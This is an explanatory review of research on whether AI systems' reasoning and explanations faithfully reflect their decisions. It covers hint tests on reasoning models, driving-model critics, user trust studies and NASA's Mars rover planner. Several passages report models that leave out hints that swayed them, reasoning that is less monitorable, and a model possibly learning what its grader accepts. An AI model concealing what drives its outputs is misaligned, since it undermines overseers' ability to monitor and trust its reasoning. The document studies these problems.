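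In one test of faithfulness, the tester asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it, although a model may also change its answer when the question is merely repeated. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. When reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) made a model exploit hints more often, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

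Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 again, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the model's family and training predicted it better than its size did. The rate also depended on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the user's opinion 53.9% of the time, but what appeared to be their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. In another experiment that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's overall rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints were used.

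The percentages also depend on the method used to judge acknowledgment. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That difference is too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models, but large enough to change the ranking of those in the middle.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it. Another possible explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most of what the thinking contains. Either way, a user who sees only the answer misses most of the acknowledgments. Some companies show outsiders only a summary of the thinking, which may also be inaccurate.

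A hint test can catch one omission but can't show that the rest of the reasoning is faithful. Answering a multiple-choice question is also very different from steering a car.

### Reasoning that an action has to pass through

Foutter and colleagues define faithful reasoning for driving models. The model sees a camera image $o$. It writes a description of the scene $z_1$, a justification for its next move $z_2$ and a short command $z_3$, such as "turn right", and then outputs a path $a$ for the car. The reasoning is *functional* if it improves the driving. It is *faithful* if the model actually computes the path through it, so that the image affects the path only by way of the text:

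$$o \to z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3 \to a$$

To test this, somebody would stop the model partway, overwrite one step with different text and let the model continue. If the tester replaces the justification with $z_2'$, the definition requires that

$$P(a \mid \text{force } z_2',\ o,\ z_1) = \sum_{z_3} P(z_3 \mid z_2')\,P(a \mid z_3)$$

The left side is the probability of each path when the tester replaces the model's justification with the new one and leaves the image and the description unchanged. The right side is the probability of each path if the model wrote a command from the new justification alone and chose the path from that command, summed over every command it might write. If the two sides are equal, the image and the description affect the path only through the justification. The same must hold when the tester overwrites any other step. For example, if the tester changes "keep lane" to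 "turn right", the car must turn right, even though the image hasn't changed and the model would otherwise have gone straight.

Taken literally, the standard is nearly impossible to meet. The words "turn right" don't specify where the corner is, so a model would have to use the image again to turn safely. A more practical version would require the text to determine which manoeuvre the car makes and let the image determine its exact path.

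Overwriting text on this scale is impractical during training, so Foutter and colleagues check whether the parts of each trace are consistent. They compare the image with the description, the description with the justification, the justification with the command, and the path with both the command and the justification. They prove that a faithful model would pass all five checks if the checker were perfect. But an unfaithful model can pass them too, since its text and path can agree just because both come from the same image. One example is the model that described a fallen tree and steered around it without using the description.

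The proof that consistency is *necessary* also assumes that each step of the model's reasoning follows from the one before. A model could break this assumption by writing "the road is clear, so brake", and then braking because it wrote "brake". The action did depend on the text, but the trace fails a check because the justification doesn't support the command. A mismatch between the command and the path is therefore better evidence of unfaithfulness than a bad argument for the command.

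Poker-playing agents sometimes draw conclusions that don't follow from their stated reasoning, and sometimes act against their stated conclusions. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found that the action contradicted the stated conclusion in only 0.7% of decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% by DeepSeek-Reasoner. The conclusions followed less reliably from the reasoning. Agents sometimes stated a rule and then misapplied it, and Haiku's misapplications almost always led to a more cautious play. Wang also shows that errors in a test can easily look like unfaithfulness. The agents normally marked their conclusion with a tag, and when a program extracted the conclusion from ordinary prose instead, the apparent rate of contradiction rose to between 22% and 26%.

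### Rewarding a driving model for consistency

Foutter and colleagues first tested whether better driving comes with better reasoning. On 200 samples, they compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models, from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the reasoning texts from the two versions differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. They also measured which version's path was closer to an expert driver's. The later version's sideways positioning improved most reliably where its reasoning was also better, but it also improved where neither text fitted the scene and where the earlier version's text was better. When the two texts were similar, the later version's position along the road improved about equally whether or not they fitted the scene.

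If the path depended heavily on the text, the two should have improved together more regularly than they did. The evidence is limited, since dividing 200 samples into several groups leaves few in each. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive rather than absent.

They then trained a driving model of their own with a critic called Pinocchio, a smaller model that estimates whether each of the five pairs is consistent. The reward combined the critic's estimates with the accuracy of the path. The paper reports gains of 4%, 18% and 1.6 times, each against a different model:

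| Test | Model trained with the critic | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all five checks, about 20,000 German scenes | 61.4% | 57.5% for a model rewarded for reasoning like an expert |
| The same | 61.4% | 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths |
| Text and path both respond properly to an added hazard, 66 scenes | 7.6% | 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5 |

The gains of 4% and 18% are in percentage points. On American scenes like those in the training data, the lead over the model rewarded for expert-like reasoning shrank to 2.4 points. The critic's model also had an average path error about 4% larger than that of the model trained only for accuracy.

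In the hazard test, an image generator added dangers such as fires and falling cyclists to real scenes. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down, and the model trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down but sped up. The critic's model wrote that it would brake, and it did. Overall, though, the critic's model succeeded in five of the 66 scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo in three. That difference is too small to establish much, and all the models failed in nearly every scene.

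Part of the gain in the larger result may come from learning what Gemini accepts, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the critic's training data and scored the final models. Gemini's judgments did match the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the cases that both judged, depending on the check. The training made text and driving agree more often, but nobody overwrote the trained model's reasoning to see whether the driving changed to match, so it is still unknown whether the driving now depends on the text.

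### An assistant that decides whether to speak

*Why2Speak* looks more closely at when a decision forms. Its agent follows a group conversation and decides at each moment whether to speak. Speaking is the right choice about 13% of the time. The agent runs on Qwen3-8B, a small language model that can use the same weights to reason before answering or to answer directly.

The model behaves so differently with and without reasoning that the two modes amount to different policies, and reasoning from one can't explain a decision made in the other. Without reasoning, the untrained model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that fell to 23.2%, but the model missed more than half of the moments when it should have spoken. A version trained to answer directly made better decisions than either mode but produced no reasoning to inspect.

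The researchers trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether it would speak. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a moment when the model went on to speak above one when it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before the model had written anything, the score was 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier given only the words of the conversation. The score was still near that level three-quarters of the way through the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. In the version trained to answer directly, a probe scored 0.997 at the start.

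This is evidence against the suspicion that the model decides first and then writes reasoning to justify the decision. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because the model may have written down its decision by the end, and the probe may only be detecting that text. In full conversations, as opposed to shortened ones, the activations did contain a modest early sign of the decision.

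The researchers therefore also altered the reasoning text. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and using neutral filler of the same length instead changed 40.3%. The first figure alone doesn't show that the model needed the missing half, because any disruption pushes this model back towards its habit of speaking every time. The difference between the two figures is a fairer measure. Keeping half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did, so the content had a modest effect.

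Each conversation came with a labelled reason for speaking, such as correcting a factual error. Agreement between the model's stated reasons and these labels rose from 0.378 to 0.425 with reinforcement learning for correct decisions, and to 0.474 when the researchers also rewarded the model for depending on its reasoning. But the labels give the reason somebody *should* speak, which may not be why the model did. The matching is also unreliable. GPT-5 sorted the stated reasons into five categories, and two people who did the same for 120 of them agreed with each other only 38.3% of the time.

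The added reward was a bonus of 0.3 for a correct decision that would have changed if the reasoning had stopped early. It didn't work, because a model can earn the bonus by needing *some* text in order to behave normally, without using what the text contains. Measured against filler, the effect of the content was 12.6 points before training, between 6.3 and 11.0 points in three training runs with the bonus, and between −7.0 and 11.0 points in three runs without it. A study that trained each version only once could have found that the bonus helped, hurt or made no difference.

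### Training a model to mention what mattered

Cheah and colleagues train explanations written after the decision, and reward them for passing a counterfactual test. One of their examples asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The tester inserts one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and suppose the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. The word changed the decision, so a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer had stayed the same, a faithful explanation should leave the word out. The reward is 1 when the explanation gets this right and 0 otherwise:

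$$r = \mathbf{1}\{\mathcal{M} \iff \mathcal{I}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is true if the insertion changed the decision, and $\mathcal{M}$ is true if the explanation mentions the insertion. The insertion changed the decision in half of the training cases, so a model could not do well by always or never mentioning it.

The researchers scored two small models by the correlation between what influenced them and what they mentioned, where 0 means that mentions carry no information and 1 means that they are always right. With random inserted words, training raised the scores from near zero to 0.536 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. With hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the scores rose from near zero to 0.664 and 0.607, respectively. The paper gives the same two figures for a separate experiment in which models only answered yes or no about the influence, so one pair may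 be an error. The models trained to answer yes or no could detect an influence but didn't mention it when asked to explain themselves, so models seem to need separate training to disclose influences.

The skill transferred to new sets of questions but hardly to new kinds of influence. Llama trained on random words scored 0.178 on hints, and no other combination showed comparable transfer. This matters in practice because engineers can train only against influences that somebody has thought of. The researchers checked only once, before training, which insertions changed the model's decisions. Some insertions may have had different effects after training, and part of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels.

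This reward avoids the flaw in the *Why2Speak* bonus because it checks the content of the explanation against a measured influence. But it doesn't make the model reason through the text. The decision comes first, and the model learns to report one thing about it.

An older method makes the text part of the agent's decision mechanism. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, trained an agent to find ducks in a simulated building. Each duck has a tag, such as "dax", and the agent must remember which room each tag is in, because the tags occasionally swap. At every step it produces a message about where it believes the tags are. Feeding the message back into the agent wasn't enough to make it influence the agent's behavior, since the agent already had the same information in its memory and could ignore the message.

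The solution was to make the message the agent's only source of information. In the most successful version, Roy and colleagues reset the agent's memory to the start of the episode at random moments and left it with only its latest message. To earn the reward, the agent had to write useful messages and follow them. The researchers tested this by injecting messages that said the required duck was in a randomly chosen room, then measuring how often the agent went there. Agents trained without resets went there barely more often than chance, while agents trained with resets went much more often, and fixed codes worked better than sentences.

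However, the test reset the agent's memory before injecting the message. The test shows that the agent can act on its messages, but in an ordinary run the agent may still rely on its memory. Resetting the memory also requires the message to contain everything the agent needs, which is easy with four ducks but unrealistic in a complicated task.

OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimization pressure on its models' reasoning because it wants to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring. In the driving study, a critic's approval earns a reward, which makes that approval weaker evidence that the text is faithful.

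### Tasks that need written steps

Resetting an agent's memory forces it to rely on what it has written. A hard enough task may also force this without any special training, which is the best reason to trust written reasoning despite the failures with planted hints. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, produces each word or fragment by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can't finish a calculation with too many consecutive steps in one pass. It can continue the calculation by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back, which means some of the computation has to go through the text.

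Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested how far this holds for an agent that manages files. The agent has to archive unlocked log files and never touch locked ones. It learns at the start which files are locked. Later, it gets messages that a background program has switched a particular file's lock. The messages don't include the lock's new state, so the agent has to work it out from the history. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When it reasoned before each command, about 2% did. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning cut the rate from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%.

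Neither filler of the same length nor an accurate table of which files were locked produced this benefit. In the most telling test, the researchers replaced the agent's reasoning with text written for a history in which one lock was different. The agent followed the new text even though its own history was still in the prompt and contradicted it. This test is close to the intervention in Foutter and colleagues' definition, and the agent's action met the definition's requirement.

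The experiment also shows that an engineer can find the mistake behind a command by reading the agent's fresh reasoning. Some agents keep their earlier reasoning as notes. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then a message announced that its lock had switched. Without fresh reasoning, it moved the newly locked file 31 times if it had its notes and 10 times if it didn't. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file 21 times, and each time the new reasoning wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked.

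The argument from difficulty still has limits. Without written steps, Qwen3-8B obeyed the rule in more than three-quarters of its attempts, so the task didn't strictly require the steps. More importantly, written reasoning can control an action without mentioning what shaped the reasoning. For example, a planted hint may lead a model to write an argument for answer B that never mentions the hint, and the argument may then produce answer B. This reasoning would pass the test that the file agent passed, because swapping the argument would change the answer.

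An incomplete account of an agent's reasoning may be enough to stop a bad action, but it isn't enough to explain why the agent took one. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that most practical uses don't require faithfulness, only that an observer can detect the properties that matter, such as an intention to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

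How much computation has to go through the text also depends on the network's design. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses recurrent depth, according to Forkast. Such a network can run its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word, so it can do longer calculations without writing them down. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports "a substantial decrease" in how well observers can monitor the model's reasoning compared with earlier models. The file experiment used two small models without recurrent depth, so its result may not hold for agents built on Astra.

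## Studies of people who receive the explanations

People who receive an agent's explanation usually can't edit the agent's network or compare the explanation with a log. Studies of these people measure their trust, understanding or decisions, not the explanation's faithfulness. To test whether people can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they have established some other way, and few studies have them.

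### Explanations from a symbolic agent's plan tree

Explanations that software derives from an agent's own plans have a good claim to be faithful. Winikoff's survey for *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* tested whether they also help people, using explanations that a program had generated from plan trees. Of the 161 responses, Winikoff discarded 30 from people who failed an attention check and 27 from people who gave inconsistent trust ratings, which left 104.

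Participants read about two systems, a robot making pancakes and a drone helping with search and rescue, in three situations each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. When the robot mixes the ingredients by hand, for example, the full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and doesn't have a mixer. The contrastive explanation is only that it doesn't have a mixer.

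People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, the median ratings for the robot and the drone were 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, and between 3.0 and 3.2 with full ones. But the medians without explanations were 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than that. In two situations, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. These were when the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and when the drone headed for a charging station because its battery was low. Both actions were sensible, so the full explanations made people's judgments worse. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex.

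The contrastive explanations could also omit the main reason for an action. For the drone with the low battery, the contrastive explanation was that it moved towards the station *instead of charging* because it wasn't at the station yet. This is true but leaves out the battery, and participants preferred the full explanation. Winikoff advises letting users name the alternative they have in mind. Contrastive explanations may be more useful after something has gone wrong. Winikoff cites an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues in which such explanations helped people assign responsibility for a driverless car's collision or near miss, though they didn't significantly improve understanding.

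One full explanation may contain a mistake, because it mentions "a task to guide the first responder" when the drone has agreed to deliver supplies. Winikoff translated the program's output into English by hand, so this could be a translation error, or the goal's name may cover both jobs. The survey had no question about whether participants noticed the mismatch. It also didn't include an agent that acted for a bad reason, so it can't show whether faithful explanations help people find faults.

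### Finding an agent that relies on the wrong cue

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues (2017) tested whether people could find a fault in an agent. They trained two agents to play Breakout by imitating an expert. One agent's screen had a few extra pixels showing the expert's most likely move, so the agent could copy the move without using the rest of the screen. The other agent's extra pixels were random. Both agents played well, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them.

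Thirty-one students watched videos of both agents, first without saliency maps and then with them. The number who correctly judged the second agent's strategy more robust rose from 11 to 18, and the number who chose the first agent's fell from 15 to 8. With the maps, 21 students recognized that the first agent relied mainly on the extra pixels.

The maps helped here, and they highlighted a cue that the researchers had planted. But no comparison group watched the plain videos twice, and 13 students still didn't pick the right agent. The cue was also unusually easy to see, because it appeared in every frame, away from the objects in the game. Atrey and colleagues' collection of untested claims includes this paper's claims about a Pong agent, so people can still draw doubtful conclusions about other agents from a method that exposes a planted cue.

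In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers that relied on a *spurious* cue, one that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The cues were a small tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues.

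Without an explanation, both groups gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4. In the group without a warning, the median fell to 3 with any of three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, lists of the most influential training images, and scores from a method called TCAV. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so the explanations made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. The lists of training images also lowered the rating of a sound classifier to 3. Only people who had received the warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty one, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names, so it works best for someone who already suspects the cause.

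Saliency maps have a similar limitation. If a hospital's X-ray classifier relies on a tag in the corner of some images, an engineer who looks only at images without the tag won't see it highlighted. Looking at tagged images only partly solves this, because Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps also tended to highlight the tag for classifiers that didn't rely on it. The students who judged the Breakout agents always had the cue on the screen and could compare the faulty agent with a sound one. An engineer with one deployed robot may lack both advantages.

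### Guessing what an agent is trying to do

A user may also want to know an agent's goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained neural agents to play the maze game Ms. Pacman with four different rewards. Depending on the reward, an agent learned to eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life quickly. One hundred people then saw moments from the game with an explanation and guessed the agent's goal. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

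| Explanation | Correct guesses | Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentences almost as well as the videos, but they guessed right about half as often from the sentences. When they were "very confident" in a guess based on a sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

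The saliency maps may still have been faithful. They covered only what influenced the next action, and an accurate map of that may reveal little about a goal. The best explanation was a recording of behaviour, which doesn't describe the network's reasoning.

Combining explanations may help people understand an agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Only those who received both saliency maps and bars showing the types of reward the agent expected did significantly better than those who received neither.

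### Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested in JAMA whether explanations would protect clinicians from a biased model. The model was a classifier that gave advice, not an agent that acted. Malcom and Smith describe the study for the researchers' university in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

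According to The Hospitalist, 226 randomly chosen clinicians saw explanations with the model's predictions, and the other 231 saw only the predictions. Each explanation was a heat map of the chest X-ray areas the model had based its prediction on. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that each clinician diagnosed two cases without help and six with it. Three of the six predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over.

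The clinicians were right 73% of the time without a model's help. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps as explanations. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. The explanations therefore reduced the loss by only 2.2 points, about a fifth.

The heat maps seem to have shown the bias fairly accurately. e-HAIL's version of the university's article includes a heat map from a model that the researchers trained to predict age but presented as a predictor of pneumonia. It highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae instead of the lungs. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

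To benefit from that map, a clinician had to notice the bones, work out that the model was estimating age, and decide to discount its prediction. The map helped only with the first step. A symbolic model's trace might have contained the rule "if the patient is 80 or over, pneumonia is likely", which is much easier to question. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test that kind of explanation.

Even with an ordinary model, saliency maps may add little to a good prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but this increase was not significant.

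### Explanations that are wrong on purpose

The most direct way to test whether people can recognize an unfaithful explanation is to give them one. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters using an AI assistant to choose headlines. Some of the assistant's responses explained the headline, and the researchers had told the language model to make some of those explanations false.

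When participants rated the responses one at a time, they trusted the assistant about equally whichever kind of explanation it gave, with average ratings near 4 out of 5. When they compared several responses side by side, they ranked the deliberately false explanations lower. Most users see only one explanation, so the one-at-a-time ratings are closer to ordinary use.

Sharma and colleagues assumed that the other explanations were faithful, which they acknowledge is a major limitation. A language model's ordinary explanation can also be false, as when Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1. Participants may have rated some explanations lower only because they sounded strange, which would not help them recognize a false explanation that sounded plausible.

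Errors in a self-driving car's explanations make people less comfortable relying on the car. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) compared accurate explanations with ones that gave the wrong reason for the car's action and ones that got both the action and the reason wrong. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports average comfort scores of 4.59, 3.48 and 2.71, respectively. Participants also became less confident in the car's driving, though it was the same in all three conditions. They could presumably check some of the explanations against what they saw on the road. That check would not catch a reason that fit the scene but played no part in the car's decision.

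An explanation can also repair trust without anyone checking whether the explanation is true. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people repeatedly rated their trust in a robot. Partway through, the robot did something that damaged their trust. By the end, average trust had recovered to 7.89 among those who received an explanation and 6.21 among those who didn't. The study didn't compare true explanations with false ones, so a convincing false explanation might have worked just as well.

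### Over-reliance on written reasoning

*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong. A language model's written reasoning might reduce over-reliance if people could use it to find mistakes, but they often misread how the reasoning works. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one, and determined the right answers with counterfactual tests. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority's answer was right only 42% of the time. So even when an agent's text influences its action, as it did for the file-managing agent, a reader can be wrong about which part mattered.

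Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured over-reliance on answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. They recruited people who had finished high school and knew the basics but would struggle to solve the problems themselves, and divided them into five groups of 25. Each person judged whether eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 were right, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

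| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| R1's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 64.6% | 52.1% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The figures for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns because each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their data only partly support this. R1's full reasoning led people to accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. The argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by five percentage points, but this is only about five judgments, since each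 group judged about 100 wrong answers. Better evidence of over-reliance comes from the clinicians who followed a biased model and from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, in which explanations made people agree more with an AI system whether or not it was right.

People accepted wrong answers least often when they read arguments for and against the answer, though the margin was again only a few judgments. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these arguments after R1 had answered, so they weren't a record of R1's reasoning. People who read them still made as many correct judgments as people who read the reasoning R1 wrote.

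## Deployed systems and accident investigations

The people in those studies mostly could not check the explanations they were given. Engineers who operate an agent, and investigators who examine it after an accident, can compare an explanation with the agent's code and recorded data. Engineers have done this for a scheduler on Mars, and investigators have done it for a fatal car crash in Arizona.

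### Scheduling a rover's day without backtracking

Since 5 October 2023, a symbolic agent called the Onboard Planner has decided when NASA's Perseverance rover works, warms its motors and sleeps. Before that, operators on Earth fixed the start time of every activity in advance, according to Parjan and Gaines in *In OBP We Trust*. The operators allowed generous margins, and activities on the earlier Curiosity rover finished 28% sooner than planned on average. People still choose Perseverance's activities and set limits on them, but the planner now picks the times. By December 2025 it had carried out more than 400 plans covering over 700 Martian days, according to Chien (2026) in *Trusted AI on Mars*.

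Operators give each activity a priority, an expected duration, a range of permitted start times and any other requirements, such as a stowed drill. The planner then takes the activities in order of priority. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) divides the planner's work on each activity into two phases. The planner first finds the time intervals that satisfy each constraint and keeps only the times that satisfy all of them. It then looks for a time when the activity would also leave enough charge in the battery, keep peak power under the limit and fit the rover's heating and sleep. Once the planner has placed an activity, it doesn't move or delete that activity in the same run, as *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) explains.

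Suppose a two-hour drive can start at any time from 10:00 to 14:00, while a one-hour set of photographs must start at 10:00 and can't overlap with the drive. If the drive has higher priority, the planner schedules it at 10:00 and leaves out the photographs. A person would move the drive to 11:00 to make room for both, and a planner that *backtracks*, or revises its earlier choices, could do the same. This planner doesn't backtrack because the search would take too long on its computer, which runs the scheduler several thousand times more slowly than a typical laptop.

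The day had room for both the drive and the photographs, but the planner placed the drive first, which left no room for the photographs. An operator told only that there was "no room" could easily misunderstand, so a faithful explanation has to mention the order in which the planner considered the two activities.

The planner runs again when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, or when one ends much earlier or later than expected. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports an average of about 16 runs per Martian day. Between runs, a separate controller can bring an activity forward or delay it. If the photographs start 20 minutes late, the controller may have delayed them, in which case the planner's trace won't contain the reason.

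### How Crosscheck explains a missing activity

Crosscheck is a ground-based tool that helps operators find out why an activity is missing from a schedule. It reads some reasons from the scheduler's output and reconstructs others by rerunning the scheduler.

Crosscheck first finds the point in the priority order at which the activity no longer fits. Suppose the photographs are 16th in the order. Crosscheck schedules the first eight activities and then tries the photographs. If they fit, the problem must come from one of the next seven activities, so Crosscheck tries again with the first 12, and keeps halving the range. Like Debrief's reruns of the fighter pilot's decisions, these shorter runs are experiments on the real program, and none of them took place when the scheduler made the original schedule.

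Leaving out activities can create false problems. For example, the photographs may require a raised mast, and the 12th activity may raise it. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the run includes every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it.

Shared heating could cause a similar problem. Two activities that use the same part of the rover can save energy by sharing its heating. An activity might therefore lack energy in a short run but fit in a longer one, where another activity has already warmed the motors. Crosscheck could then point to the wrong step, because halving the range works only if an activity that has stopped fitting never fits again. Agrawal and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and it may be rare.

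After finding the step, Crosscheck looks for conflicting constraints by checking each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, until it finds the smallest groups that no time can satisfy. Suppose the photographs take an hour, must run between 10:00 and 12:00, and must follow a drive that ends at 11:30. Either constraint is easy to satisfy alone, but together they leave only half an hour, so Crosscheck would report that pair. The number of possible groups doubles with every added constraint, but in realistic plans Agrawal and colleagues never needed a group larger than three.

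The scheduler never examined that pair separately. It combined all the constraints and found no time left, so Crosscheck's answer is not a step from the trace. The answer is closer to the sufficient reasons computed for decision trees, because these two constraints guarantee the failure whatever the others are. It is still exact for the run that Crosscheck examined, because Crosscheck uses the scheduler's own intervals.

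If an activity fails in the second phase, Crosscheck can read the reasons directly. The scheduler outputs a reason for each candidate time it rejects, such as too little energy or a heater that can't run at that hour. Crosscheck displays all of these reasons, so this part of the explanation is an ordinary execution trace.

Operators may still not know from the trace what to change, since many earlier activities can contribute to an energy shortage. Crosscheck lists these activities in order of energy use. In one published example, warming the driving motors comes first, at about 836,000 watt-seconds. In 2020 the list also included activities from before the battery was last full, which could not have contributed to the shortage. Although the figures were accurate, an operator could have rescheduled one of these activities without reducing the shortage.

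During weekly test sessions, operators could usually use Crosscheck's short notes to work out what to change. To do so, they needed to know that the scheduler works in priority order, and terms such as "valid interval" were unfamiliar to people without a background in scheduling. Agrawal and colleagues don't report how many diagnoses were right.

### The same algorithm on Earth and on Mars

Crosscheck explains schedules produced by Copilot, a scheduler on Earth. Copilot contains the same core algorithm as the planner on the rover, according to *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021). Copilot is therefore much better evidence about the rover's planner than a surrogate tree is about a neural network.

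The two programs still receive different inputs. A drive may end early on Mars, or the motors may be warmer than expected. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, warn that the rover's schedule can differ greatly from the one made on Earth. Crosscheck can explain faithfully why Copilot left out the photographs, but Copilot's schedule is only a prediction of what the rover will do.

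Explaining a decision made on Mars requires the rover's own inputs. Sending every step of every run to Earth would use too much data, so the rover sends a snapshot of each schedule, including the conditions at the start and end. A diagnostic program, test_gen, then reruns the flight scheduling code from the starting conditions to regenerate the full trace.

A regenerated trace is as good as a recorded one if the code is the same version, the snapshot contains everything the planner used, and the same inputs always lead to the same steps. Engineers can partly check this by comparing the regenerated schedule with the snapshot. Any difference means something is missing or wrong, but an intermediate step could still differ even if the two match, though this is unlikely when the code is the same. Reich and Chien describe the tool but don't report how often its schedules match.

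Engineers could also rerun a neural network from saved inputs, but they would have to interpret its activations. A step in the planner's trace already has a readable meaning, such as "not enough energy at 14:10".

### What testers and operators found

An explanation that cites a rule is useful only if the software follows the rule as people understand it. Parjan and Gaines report that testers checked 154 requirements for the planner's first release and found 57 anomalies, which the team fixed or worked around. In one test, activity C required activity A to succeed and activity B to finish. When the tester made A fail, the planner dropped C but kept the activities after it, as intended.

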